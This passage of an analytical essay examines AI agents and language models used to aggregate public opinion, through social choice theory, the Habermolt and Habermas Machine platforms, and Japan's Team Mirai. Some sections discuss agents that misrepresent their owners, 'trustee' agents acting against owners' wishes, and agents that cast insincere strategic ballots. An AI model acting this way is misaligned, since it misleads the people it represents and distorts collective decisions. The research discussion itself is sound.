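Untrained agents clearly lowered the payoffs. Trained agents changed them little or not at all, whether they replaced one member or the whole group. A separate language model also judged how good the revised statements were compared with those based on the real critiques. Replacing everyone with the small untrained agent lowered this score by 30%, but replacing one member lowered it by only 13%. Jarrett and colleagues think this is probably because the mediator disregards critiques that stand out from the rest. If so, an agent could misstate an unusual member's objection and still score well, because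 the objection would have had little effect anyway.

The payoffs also came from a model that predicts agreement, so nobody asked the participants whether they felt well represented. The researchers intend their agents for simulating a procedure before people use it, not for replacing people in real decisions.

*From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) points out that researchers usually test AI representatives as delegates, which repeat their owners' stated preferences. It argues that researchers should also consider trustees, which act in their owners' best interests even against the owners' immediate wishes. Comparing a trustee's votes with its owner's would not be a fair test, so to test it somebody would have to decide what the owner's best interests are.

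### Predicting choices in Brazil

Gudiño-Rosero's main evidence on individual citizens first appeared in a 2024 paper with Umberto Grandi and Hidalgo. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, a website showed volunteers pairs of policy proposals and asked which they preferred. The 67 proposals came from the programmes of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. The 267 participants made 8,719 choices, an average of about 33 each out of 2,211 possible pairs. The researchers trained six language models on the choices of half the participants and had the models predict the choices of the other half.

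The best model, Llama 2, was right 76.7% of the time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo 70.4%. In 21 of 24 comparisons, the models did better than a simple rule that people always prefer the proposals of the candidate on their own side of politics. They also correctly predicted about 65% to 77% of choices between two proposals from the same programme, where the simple rule makes no prediction. All six models are now old, and newer ones would probably do better.

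However, the models received only characteristics such as age, sex, education, location and political leaning for each person in the test. Two people with the same profile would get the same prediction, even if they thought differently. The test therefore shows how well a model can predict a type of person, but a personal agent would need to predict an individual.

In a large electorate, agents that are right only 77% of the time may still produce the right result if their errors are equally common on both sides. Suppose 52% of people prefer *y* to *x*. If every agent has the same 77% chance of voting correctly, *y* still wins with about 51%. But if agents are right 80% of the time for people who prefer *x* and 70% of the time for people who prefer *y*, *x* wins with 54%. These figures are invented, but Gudiño-Rosero found that all six models predicted liberals' choices better than those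 of conservatives and centrists, and college-educated people's choices better than other people's.

The researchers also tested whether predictions could improve an estimate of what the whole group wanted. They took a random sample of participants, added predicted choices for a fifth of the others, and compared the totals with those of all 267 people. With a 5% sample, or about 13 people, the estimate accounted for about 75% of the variation in the true totals, up from about 30% without the predictions. With a 25% sample, the gain was only 7 to 10 percentage points.

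The total for each proposal was its win rate:

$$W_i = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}}{\sum_j (w_{ij} + w_{ji})}$$

Here *w*ᵢⱼ is the number of times that people chose proposal *i* over proposal *j*, so a proposal's win rate is the share of its comparisons that it won. Gudiño-Rosero describes the win rate as inspired by the Borda count. If the seven voters compared every pair, *b* would have a win rate of 64%, *a* 57% and *c* 29%. A perfect prediction of these totals would put *b* first, although four of the seven prefer *a*. The 75% therefore measures how well the models reproduced one aggregation rule that the researchers chose.

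The thesis also describes agents for Swiss members of parliament, built from two decades of legislative records. When agents from the same party deliberated, their joint statements often covered more of the party's internal views than its official communications did. This was mainly true of left and centre parties. Another chapter shows that what participants write can steer the consensus an AI system produces.

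### What agents say when their owners are absent

*Habermolt* provides evidence from a public platform of the same name. By May 2026, the platform had hosted 140 deliberations, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes on the answers. It then joins deliberations on a schedule, writing an opinion and ranking the candidate group statements in each one. Users can also ask for an interview on a particular topic before their agent takes part.

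Agents that acted alone wrote more uniform opinions than agents whose users were first interviewed on the topic. On a measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 means identical, opinions in the same deliberation averaged 0.745 without an interview and 0.649 with one. In the most extreme case, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Opinions from agents that users ran on outside software were just as similar, so the tendencies of a single model probably do not explain the result. Longer notes did not make the opinions more varied. However, only 33 opinions followed a topic interview, and people who complete one may differ from other users.

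One likely explanation is that the agent falls back on the model's default view of the subject. In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab makes the related point that language models reproduce average behaviour well and outliers badly. This could undo the protections for minorities discussed earlier. On a slate of five statements, a united group must make up at least 20% of the public to have a claim to one. Suppose a group makes up 25%. If a quarter of its agents drift towards the average view, fewer than 19% of all agents still represent the group's view, and it loses its claim.

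Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, use game theory to study how much people would tell their agents. In their model, an agent's expected position is a mixture of its owner's view *θ* and the model's default *μ*:

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta'] = \lambda\theta + (1-\lambda)\mu$$

The weight *λ* rises from 0 to 1 as the owner reveals more, but revealing more takes effort. Suppose Alice and Bob are planning a weekend. On a scale from quiet to sociable, Alice's ideal is 20, Bob's is 70 and the default is 50. If they speak for themselves and split the difference, they get 45. If Alice instead tells her agent enough to make *λ* one half, and Bob tells his agent nothing, the agents' positions are 35 and 50. The average is 42.5, which is closer to Alice's ideal than the 45 she gets by speaking for herself.

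In this model, people on opposite sides of the default compete to inform their agents. People on the same side can leave this work to each other, since either one's effort moves the decision in a direction both like. Two people with ideals of 60 and 90 are allies if the default is 50 but opponents if it is 75. When Bob stays silent, his agent still takes part and supports the default, unlike in an ordinary abstention. Chen and colleagues assume that the decision is the average of the agents' positions, which is itself an aggregation rule, and recommend studying others.

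Owners could catch these errors by checking what their agents wrote, but of the 91 Habermolt users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the platform, only 8 had ever revised one. The rest may have been satisfied with their agents or may never have looked. The platform sends a weekly email that highlights the action most likely to misrepresent the user. Correcting an agent's notes changes only its future contributions, so a mistake can remain in every deliberation the agent has already joined.

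### Ranking a statement that nobody has judged

Habermolt's agents can add new candidate statements at any time, but the Schulze method requires every agent to rank every statement. The platform therefore inserts each new statement in the middle of every existing agent's ranking. *Habermolt* calls this an unbiased starting position that agents can later adjust. However, the platform's records contain only one ranking per agent in each deliberation, which suggests that adjustments were rare.

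This step is an aggregation choice, because it determines how the new statement fares against each of the others before any agent has compared them. Suppose a statement *d* is added to the nine-person example used earlier for the Schulze method, in which *a* wins. With three existing statements, the median rank is second, so *d* goes there and the old second choice moves down. Leaving that statement second and putting *d* immediately below it would seem just as neutral.

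| Opponent | Result for *d* if placed second | Result for *d* if placed third |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | Wins 5–4 | Loses 6–3 |
| *b* | Wins 6–3 | Loses 7–2 |
| *c* | Wins 7–2 | Loses 5–4 |

If *d* is placed second, it beats every other statement and becomes the group statement, but if it is placed third, it loses to all of them, even though nobody has expressed a view on it in either case. When the number of existing statements is even, a new statement can be placed exactly in the middle, where it cannot beat all the others, but this is still a decision about how to interpret agents' silence. The platform could instead put new statements last, or leave them out of the count until enough agents have ranked them.

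*Habermolt* also compares ten ways of producing a group statement, using the agents' opinions from ten deliberations. Two language models, GPT and Claude, judged how well each statement represented the agents and how easily a policymaker could act on it. To judge representation, they compared each statement with one that a language model wrote from a single plain prompt containing all the opinions. The table shows the three methods that *Habermolt* found had the best combinations of these qualities, with GPT's score before Claude's.

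| Method | Preferred to the plain statement | Ease of acting on it (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Schulze method, agents' own statements | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| Bradley–Terry scores, same rankings | 57% / 88% | 2.3 / 1.6 |
| Single request for a specific statement | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |

*Habermolt* concludes that designers must trade representativeness against specificity, since a statement close to everyone's view tends to be vague. This is plausible, but the judges disagreed sharply about how representative the specific statement was, and the Claude judge's scores showed very little loss of representativeness. The Schulze and Bradley–Terry results were similar, so the counting rule seems to have mattered less on average than who wrote the statements and with what instructions. Because the results are averages over ten deliberations, the rule could still have decided the winner in an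 individual one. The judges were AI systems reading users' profiles, so they may have missed the same errors that the agents made in representing those users.

### Whether strength of preference gives a way out

A personal agent might know how much its owner cares about each option as well as the order. This seems to offer the extra information that Sen recommends. But as Sen proved, measuring each person's strength of preference separately does not avoid Arrow's result. Suppose three agents give these scores to two options:

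| | Ann | Ben | Cara | Total | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 8 | 3 | 4 | 15 | 3 |
| *y* | 2 | 5 | 6 | 13 | 2 |

Option *x* has both the higher total and the higher minimum. If Ben's scores are multiplied by ten, as if his agent had used a scale up to 100, the totals become 42 for *x* and 58 for *y*, so *y* wins. If Ben's scores are instead left unchanged and ten is added to both of Ann's, *x* still has the higher total, but *y* has the higher minimum, by 5 to 3. Both sets of numbers describe each person equally well. More data about Ben can show how he would trade one thing for another, but not how many of his points equal one of Ann's.

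Different rules require different comparisons between people, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on social choice. Adding up welfare requires comparing one person's gain with another's loss. Giving priority to the worst off requires comparing levels of welfare, such as whether Ann would be worse off under *y* than Ben under *x*. A cruder rule, like a simple measure of poverty, counts how many people fall below a line, which must mean the same thing for everybody. Agents could apply this rule by reporting which options their owners find unacceptable, but the rule ignores every other difference in welfare.

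Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, finds that even when both levels and differences of welfare can be compared between people, the possible rules must ignore a range of questions about distribution. The encyclopedia entry describes a theorem of this kind, in which, under a few further conditions, a rule must either add up welfare or give the worst off absolute priority, apart from how it breaks ties.

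A compromise that gives the worse off some extra weight also needs scores with a meaningful zero. The 2022 version of the Habermas Machine offered one such compromise, which ranks statements by the product of the members' scores. In the earlier example, it preferred five scores of 5 to scores of 7, 7, 7, 7 and 1. If the researchers had numbered the same seven answers from 11 to 17 instead of 1 to 7, the second set would have won, by 918,731 to 759,375.

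If one model read everybody's messages, it would produce numbers that look comparable but might partly reflect how forcefully people write. Lehtinen's *A Welfarist Critique of Social Choice Theory* defends comparisons of welfare between people as a legitimate part of voting theory. These comparisons are easiest to defend when welfare means something like resources or basic needs. An agent could report that a new road would double its owner's journey to work, which others could check. Such reports would help much less with a question such as abortion, where people disagree about values.

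### Whether agents would vote strategically

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that a false ballot will sometimes get a voter a result they prefer, and in a small election an agent can easily search for such a ballot. With six options there are only 720 possible rankings, so an agent that knew the other ballots could try them all. Habermolt displays how the agents have ranked each statement, which would help an agent trying to manipulate the result.

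An agent can also vote strategically with much less information. In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) trained more than 100,000 small neural networks to do this in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Each network received its own voter's preferences and one summary of the others', such as the number of first places for each candidate. The researchers tested eight voting methods and used three models to generate voters' preferences. Under two of the three models, sufficiently large networks learned to manipulate all eight methods to their voters' benefit when the summary showed only which candidate in each pair a majority preferred.

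How much a voter could gain from manipulation depended heavily on the voting method. The Borda count was very easy to manipulate. Instant runoff was quite resistant when voters had limited information, but a voter with full information could exploit it. Minimax and Split Cycle, two methods based on head-to-head majorities, were the most resistant overall. Minimax picks the candidate whose worst defeat is narrowest, and Split Cycle discards the narrowest majority in each cycle and then picks an unbeaten candidate.

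The Schulze method always chooses from among Split Cycle's winners, but the researchers did not test it. It may not be as resistant to manipulation as Split Cycle, since Stable Voting, which also chooses from among those winners, was easier to manipulate with ten voters than with eleven. Computational difficulty gave limited protection. Finding a beneficial false ballot under the Nanson method is provably hard when the number of candidates can grow, but the networks learned to cast such ballots in these small elections.

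These were specialised networks, and whether language models vote strategically is a separate question. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) presents a test with 600 small elections. A program tries every possible ballot in each election to determine whether a model missed a lie that would have helped it or told one that did not. The test also varies whether the instructions encourage honesty or strategy. Its designers have published exact baselines but no results for language models, so the question remains open.

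Most of this work considers one manipulator among honest voters, but if many people used similar agents, the agents might all adopt the same strategy. In the seven-voter Borda election, one supporter of *a* can make *a* tie with *b* by falsely ranking *c* second. If two or three of the four supporters' agents do this, *a* wins outright. If all four do, *a* and *c* tie with 8 points each and *b* falls to 5. Breaking the tie by lot would then give these voters an even chance of *c*, their last choice, when honest ballots would have elected *b*, their second choice.

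Strategic voting is not always harmful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on social choice, Dowding and Martin van Hees distinguish between sincere and insincere manipulation. A supporter of Ralph Nader who voted for Al Gore to keep George W. Bush out was manipulating sincerely, because they preferred Gore to the likely result. An agent that moves *c* into second place is manipulating insincerely, because it promotes an option its owner dislikes. Lehtinen also argues that strategic voting can be beneficial. This could happen if people who mildly prefer a hopeless candidate vote instead to stop one they strongly oppose, because the result then takes some account of strength of preference.

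A platform could instruct its agents to cast only honest ballots. By Jarrett and colleagues' definition, such an agent would faithfully represent an owner who would have voted honestly, even if a false ballot would have served that owner better. But Habermolt also accepts agents that users run on their own software and can instruct differently.

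## Whether the designers become the real principal

Habermolt's operators had to decide where a new statement goes in the ranking of an agent that has never read it. The other systems' developers made similar decisions.

| System | What goes in | Who writes the options | How the system combines the input | What happens to Arrow's conditions | Who chose the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habermas Machine (2024) | Written opinions, predicted and real rankings | A language model | Schulze method | Gives up independence | Google DeepMind |
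| Proportional veto core | Rankings, mostly predicted | A language model | Vetoes in proportion to numbers | Returns acceptable options, not a ranking | Academic researchers |
| Generative social choice | Written opinions, predicted ratings | A language model | A slate that represents groups by size | Returns a slate and compares ratings between people | Academic researchers |
| Collective Constitutional AI | Votes to agree, disagree or pass | Participants and researchers, after moderation | Group-aware consensus | Limits ballots to two levels and gives up independence | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project |
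| OpenAI's collective alignment | Rankings of responses, with reasons | A researcher or a model | Internal review | No fixed rule to test | OpenAI |
| Moral Machine system | Choices between two outcomes | The website | Average of fitted weights | Compares strength of preference between people | Academic researchers |
| Pooled chatbot training | Choices between two responses | Usually a language model | Bradley–Terry scores, in effect a Borda count | Gives up independence | Developers, often by default |
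| Habermolt | Interviews, agents' rankings | AI agents | Schulze method | Gives up independence | The platform's operators |

The public did not choose the rule in any of these cases. An agent's principal is the party whose instructions it actually carries out. For a system that finds the popular will, that party should be the public. Wichers, in *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* (2026), objects that people who are not on any ballot make the value choices in such systems. If that is right, the designers may be the real principal.

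### The case against the designers

The argument runs as follows:

1. No aggregation rule is neutral.
2. Every system that turns many opinions into one result uses an aggregation rule.
3. Different defensible choices can produce different results from the same input.
4. Whoever makes those choices without answering to the public directs the result.
5. The designers make them, so the designers are the real principal.

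Voting theorists call a rule "neutral" if it treats all options alike, as plurality rule, the Borda count and the Schulze method do. The argument depends on a broader sense, in which a neutral rule would take no side on what makes a collective choice good. No rule is neutral in that sense when people disagree about three or more options, because it has to favour, for example, either a narrow majority or a minority with strong objections. With two options, all three rules reduce to a majority vote, but even that gives the losing side nothing.

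Any procedure that assigns an outcome to every possible input implements some rule, even if nobody wrote it down, as Abramowitz and Mattei (2025) point out in *Axiomatic Choice*. This would include the AI Reflector that Revel and Pénigaud describe, a language model that questions each person about their views and then writes a synthesis straight from everybody's answers, perhaps without a table of predicted ratings or a voting formula. Revel and Pénigaud ask whether such syntheses would follow the majority or represent groups according to their size, and suggest testing this with deliberately unbalanced sets of opinions.

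An unwritten rule is harder for the public to check, and Revel and Pénigaud rate their own proposal as less interpretable than polls or Polis. But an unwritten rule also slightly weakens the argument that the designers become the real principal, because designers who cannot say what rule their system follows are hardly using that rule to give the system instructions.

### How often the choice changes the result

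The seven-voter election shows that defensible rules can pick different winners. How much this matters depends on how often it happens. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) counts how many real elections and polls had a Condorcet winner.

| Source of ballots | Elections or polls | Share with a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| United States, mostly public elections | 538 | 99.6% |
| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 98.7% |
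| Australian states and mayors | 328 | 100% |
| Free internet polling service | 22,309 | 73.6% |

*Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) found that voting rules usually agree, mainly because most elections have a strong Condorcet winner, a candidate who beats every rival outright in one-on-one comparisons. In elections without one, average agreement between rules was 0.27 to 0.48 lower on the measure used. So in ordinary elections, whoever picks the rule rarely decides the winner.

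The internet polls look more like the AI systems. Those with a Condorcet winner averaged nine options and 33 ballots, and the Habermas Machine has 16 drafts and five people. Some of the polls without a Condorcet winner probably had ties rather than cycles, since ties are common in small groups, but when there is a tie the result still depends on the voting rule.

Voting rules can choose different winners even when there is a Condorcet winner. In the 2009 election for mayor of Burlington, Vermont, Andy Montroll was the Condorcet winner, but the city's instant runoff elected Bob Kiss, and plurality rule would have elected Kurt Wright.

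Sixteen of the American and Scottish elections had no Condorcet winner. The Schulze method and two similar rules agreed on the winner in all of them, apart from ties. BallotRank, a new rule that Todd and Volić adapted from an algorithm for ranking web pages, agreed with the other three in only six. BallotRank's winner can also depend on an adjustable setting. In one Aberdeenshire ward in 2022, it picks Hazel Smith if the setting is 0.85 or lower and Moray Grant if it is higher, while the other rules pick Sam Payne. The ward had three seats, and all three candidates were elected.

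Rules that agree on the winner may still rank the other candidates differently. Sana, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms*, applied five rules to the ballots from a ward in Renfrewshire. Cathy McEwan came first under all five, but Kate Hughes came second under one rule and last under two others. Such differences matter for a system that takes many items from a list, as Anthropic's experiment did. *Proportionality in Practice* (2025) compared proportional rules for electing several people at once, and its results are somewhat reassuring. Every pair of rules but one chose the same people in most elections, and when two rules differed, it was often by a single person.

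Rules designed to bridge divisions can depart much further from a simple count. Remesh favours statements with high approval across demographic groups that its operators define in advance. In Revel and Pénigaud's example, 80% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans approve of one statement, while 30% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans approve of another. The second counts as better at bridging the divide because at least 30% of each party approves of it, compared with only 10% of Republicans for the first. If the parties are equal in size, however, the first has more support overall, at 45% against 32.5%. A rule that looked only at approval in the less supportive party would even prefer a statement with one supporter in each party to a statement that every Democrat and no Republican supported. Grouping people by age or region instead of party could reverse the result.

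Earlier tests with real groups found no reliable difference between three formulas for adding up members' scores. The formula may therefore matter less, on average, than the list of options and how the designers divide people into groups.

### Influence and command

The claim that designers direct the result is the weakest step in the argument. The people who introduced instant-runoff voting in Burlington affected who became mayor, since Wright would have won under plurality rule. But they could not have known who would stand or how people would vote, and nobody would call them the city's real rulers. Everyone who drafts an election law has this kind of influence. Designers who fix a rule before seeing any opinions, and cannot predict its results, do not dictate the outcome even though they influence it.

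The public's influence also counts against the claim. If changing people's input changes the output, they are giving the system instructions too. When researchers left some members' opinions out of the 2022 version of the Habermas Machine, those members agreed less with the statement it produced. If the Americans in Anthropic's experiment had voted differently, they would have produced a different list of rules. This differs from Arrow's dictator, who gets their way whatever anyone else prefers.

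The comparison with election law fails if designers can see the results and try again. An official who could read Burlington's ballots before choosing the voting rule could have made any of three candidates mayor. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (Berker, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes the general case. Suppose someone has a list of neutral rules, meaning rules that treat all options alike, and always uses whichever one ranks option *a* highest. The procedure is biased towards *a* even though each rule is neutral. A government can't easily rerun an election until it likes the result, but a developer can privately recount the same data under new settings with little effort. Adjustments can also be well meant, like the changes Anthropic's staff made to the public model's harmlessness training.

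Election laws are also public. Revel and Pénigaud argue that in a legitimate system, the rules must be evident to everyone, and everyone must know that they are. A ballot paper meets this standard much better than a threshold inside a program.

Designers may also control the options, which gives them power even under a fixed and public rule. Wichers cites the political theorist Robert Dahl, who held that citizens must be able to decide what goes on the agenda. In AI development, the agenda includes decisions that come long before any vote. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, list several of these decisions:

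- whether to build the system at all
- which data to collect
- who labels the data, and with what labels
- which type of model to use
- what to train the model to achieve

They observe that a few people now make many of these decisions centrally, and argue that meaningful collective control has to cover all of these decisions.

However, those people may work for different organisations, and some effects occur without anyone deciding on them. Wichers describes a working paper by Sho Miyazaki and Andrew Hall on voting advice in Japan's 2026 election. Five major chatbots kept recommending the Japanese Communist Party to simulated left-leaning voters, although more moderate parties held similar positions on the issues tested. This advice did not follow the voters' wishes, and nobody has shown that the developers wanted it. The chatbots could freely read the party's website and newspaper, while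 most major Japanese news outlets had blocked AI companies from collecting their articles.

The full conclusion that the designers become the real principal is therefore too strong for a system with a fixed public rule and options that people supply themselves. The designers of such a system resemble unelected drafters of an election law. People can reasonably object to that role, but it doesn't make the designers the principal. The conclusion fits much better when designers write the options, keep the settings private and can revise both after seeing the output.

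### Whether the public could choose the rule

The public could choose the rule instead of the unelected designers, but that choice would need a rule as well, and so would the choice of that rule. In the three-voter Condorcet cycle, a chair can make any of the three options win by choosing the order of votes. If the voters choose the order themselves and can foresee which option each order elects, they will rank the three orders just as they rank the three winners. Majority preferences over the orders then form a cycle too, in which the order that elects *a* beats the one that elects *b*, which beats the one that elects *c*, which beats the one that elects *a*.

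The regress is less of a problem if people choose a rule before they know whom it will favour. They then have to judge it by its general properties, and people who disagree about taxes might still agree on how to count votes about taxes. People also have to decide who takes part and how much each group counts. Bachmann and colleagues think these decisions also need to be made democratically, perhaps by a deliberative council with expert advisers.

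Berker and colleagues propose letting the ballots help to choose. Their method splits the voters into two halves at random, applies each rule on a list to both halves, and picks the rule whose two results differ least on average:

$$\text{chosen rule} = \underset{f \in F}{\arg\min}\; \mathbb{E}\big[d\big(f(\sigma_1), f(\sigma_2)\big)\big]$$

Here *F* is the list of rules, and *σ*₁ and *σ*₂ are the two halves of the ballots. The distance *d* is the number of pairs of options that the two results put in opposite orders, plus a half for each pair tied in either result.

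Suppose 100 voters rank the options *a*, *b*, *c*; 100 rank them *a*, *c*, *b*; and 100 rank them *b*, *c*, *a*. Option *a* has 200 first places, *b* has 100 and *c* has none, so two random halves of the voters will nearly always agree under plurality rule. A rule that counts only last places does badly because each option has exactly 100, so whenever one half puts *a* ahead of *b*, the other half must put *b* ahead of *a*. The method therefore picks plurality rule.

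This would make it harder for an incumbent to pick a convenient rule, but consistency is a limited goal. In the example, both halves keep choosing *a*, which a third of the voters rank last. A rule that ignored the ballots and always returned the same ranking would be perfectly consistent, so Berker and colleagues consider only rules that treat voters alike and options alike. Someone also has to draw up the list of rules and decide how to measure disagreement.

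Choosing between rules also leads to new impossibility results. Berker and colleagues prove that no method of picking a rule can treat all voters alike and also meet these three demands:

- If every ballot is turned upside down, the chosen rule is too, so that counting first places becomes counting last places.
- If everything below first place on the ballots is noise, the method picks plurality rule.
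- If a rule suits two separate groups of voters, it suits them together.

They drop the last demand in their own method. They argue that a rule that suits two groups separately need not suit them together, especially if the groups' rankings follow different patterns. They also show that voters can hurt an option by moving it up their ballots, even when no rule on the list allows this, because the change may lead the method to pick a different rule.

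Any method that chooses among the rules on the list keeps some guarantees that all of them share, such as electing a Condorcet winner when there is one or respecting unanimous preferences. A public could therefore agree on a few minimum conditions and leave the remaining choice to a procedure like this one, which would narrow the disagreement without ending the regress.

Abramowitz and Mattei found a further difficulty with stating principles and letting a system work out the decisions. For example, a town charter might require officials to follow the standing order "always evacuate" during a flood and the order "always stay" at other times. An AI system that evacuates the town only during floods reaches the required result every time. But it follows a third order, "check for a flood", which the charter does not accept, so every one of its decisions breaks the charter. The charter is absurd,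 but the same thing can happen with more sensible principles that concern both how people decide and what they decide. Checking that results fit the public's principles is therefore not enough to show that the system followed them.

### Advice or binding decisions

Revel and Pénigaud would avoid much of this trouble by making the output non-binding. In their view, the collective will is indeterminate because voting rules can give different results and because people's preferences depend on how someone asks for them. For example, a secret ballot, which protects voters from pressure, can give a different result from a public one, which makes voters answerable, and there is no way to say which result shows the real will. A synthesis should therefore work like a compass, which suggests a direction without fixing the route. Any claim to have captured the people's will perfectly could become a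 reason to silence opponents.

But indeterminacy cannot be the whole case against binding use, because elections have the same problem and their results bind. Revel and Pénigaud raise this objection themselves and give three further reasons:

- People can see how a vote treats them as equals, but not how a language model weighs their words.
- A language model cannot answer for its decisions as an official can.
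- If people came to believe that the system knew best, they would stop thinking of themselves as entitled to disagree.

These are strong reasons against a system that writes a summary by an unknown rule, but weaker ones against a system that counts real votes by a published formula, especially if a named official has to answer for the result.

There is also a case for making the output binding. If it only informs decisions, somebody else chooses which parts to follow and comes closer to being the principal. OpenAI's staff had this power over the proposals drawn from the public's answers, whereas in Anthropic's experiment the votes selected the statements. In *Democracy's Compression Problem* (Reboot Democracy, 2026), Beth Simone Noveck warns that consultation with no link to action becomes "performative listening" and makes people cynical.

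Ireland's Citizens' Assembly on abortion suggests a way to combine the two. Wichers notes that its 99 randomly selected members could only recommend a change, which about 66% of voters then approved. The assembly shaped the proposal, but the authority came from a vote that everyone understood. An AI system could likewise propose laws for voters to approve. Directly binding results seem easier to justify for narrower decisions that are easy to reverse, such as a chatbot's default tone, if people cast the votes themselves.

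### Team Mirai

Team Mirai, a Japanese political party, already uses AI to gather public opinion but does not treat the output as binding. Takahiro Anno, a software engineer and science fiction writer, founded the party in May 2025. In February 2026 it won 11 seats in the lower house, with almost 7% of the vote. According to Schneier on Security's *Japan’s Team Mirai Uses Tech to Bolster Democracy, Not Undermine It* (2026), a sympathetic account that draws on conversations with Anno, voters asked the party's software more than 38,000 questions and made more than 6,000 policy suggestions. They also spent about 8,000 hours with an AI interviewer that explains issues and challenges their thinking.

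In August 2026, Anno told HuffPost Korea how the party uses this input. The party publishes its manifesto on GitHub, a site where programmers edit code together, and anyone can propose a change. It adopted some proposals during the election campaign. Another platform explains bills before parliament in plain language and collects opinions on them. The party's members have used these opinions to question the government. One person can currently submit many opinions, so Anno plans to connect the platform to Japan's national identity system.

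No formula combines all this into a policy. The biggest issue of the election was the cost of living, and the major parties promised to cut the national sales tax. Team Mirai reviewed dozens of public suggestions and decided to keep the tax unchanged, while offering a child tax credit and lower social insurance contributions. Wichers reports that a significant minority of voters had doubts about a tax cut, and the party chose to represent them.

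Team Mirai's leaders thus decide what the party stands for, but they do so openly, and voters can choose another party. Because the contributors chose to take part, their suggestions don't measure the popular will, but a party with 7% of the vote doesn't need to measure it. Neither Anno nor Schneier on Security gives the number of suggestions that the party adopted, so it's harder to say how much influence the contributors had.

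Even here, some of the choices were hard to see. The parts of the chatbot's code that the party released included a list of blocked terms, which limited what the chatbot would say on some issues. Wichers says it is unclear whether the party knew about these restrictions. The chatbot also ran on Anthropic's Claude, which has limits of its own. Anno told Schneier on Security that the Liberal Democratic Party, Japan's dominant party, has agreed to use two of Team Mirai's other tools. If most parties use the same software, voters will find it harder to escape its restrictions by switching parties.

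### What might keep designers in check

Publishing the rule deals with secrecy and helps people find mistakes. In a 2022 school board election in Oakland, California, the counting software wrongly declared Nick Resnick the winner. Officials corrected the error and announced that Mike Hutchinson had won by 256 votes. They could call it an error only because the law said how to count the ballots. The designers of an AI system would have to publish its settings, prompts and moderation criteria as well as its formula. To prevent adjustment after the fact, they would have to do this before collecting any opinions and explain any later change.

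Publishing code does not by itself let people change anything, and Wichers points out that people who can inspect code cannot necessarily contest the values in it. But outsiders learned of Team Mirai's blocked terms only because the party had released its code.

Reporting the result under several rules would show how much the designers' choice mattered. If plurality rule, the Borda count and the Schulze method all pick the same statement, the complaint about the counting rule loses most of its force. If they differ, the operator could ask people to vote on the leading statements. An operator could also publish a measure of how far the result depends on the list. Sana and colleagues remove each option in turn, recount, and add up how many swaps of neighbouring options separate the new order from the old. With *m* options, the score is

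$$\sigma = 1 - \frac{\text{total swaps}}{m\binom{m-1}{2}}$$

A score of 1 means that removing an option never changes the order of the others. In the Renfrewshire ward, which had five candidates, up to 30 swaps were possible. The Borda count scored 0.93, with two swaps, and the single transferable vote, a form of instant runoff for electing several people, scored 0.73, with eight. Across all 1,070 Scottish elections, the Borda count had the best score more often than any other method. But nobody was padding those lists with extra candidates to help a favourite, as the organiser of the university reception did with drinks. The score also doesn't account for options that never made the list.

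That problem calls for somebody outside the company to control the questions and options. A citizens' assembly is the obvious candidate, but Revel and Pénigaud warn that such assemblies depend on sponsors and organisers, who choose the experts and set the priorities. Assemblies have so far struggled to redefine the questions they are given. Giving one control over an AI system's questions could therefore just replace one set of designers with another, though a public body is easier to hold to account than a company. Revel and Pénigaud see more promise in groups that use the tools on their own questions, which requires the tools to be widely available.

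People also need a way to challenge a particular result. Noveck proposes that AI summaries of public input should be faithful to what people said, preserve disagreement, let readers trace each claim to the evidence, and connect clearly to a decision. The people a summary represents should also be able to contest it. Tracing claims is difficult when a language model writes the summary because, as Revel and Pénigaud point out, a model that has to justify its text may invent a plausible explanation.

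Ballots are easier to trace. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* requires that whenever a rule excludes an option, anyone can identify the voters or the better options responsible. Under an approval threshold, for instance, an objector can count the approvals and see how many more the option needed. They might still object to the threshold itself, which could reasonably be 40% for one purpose and 90% for another. If the developer rules on that objection, it also has the last word. A real right to contest the threshold would need a court, regulator or elected body that could order a recount under a different one.
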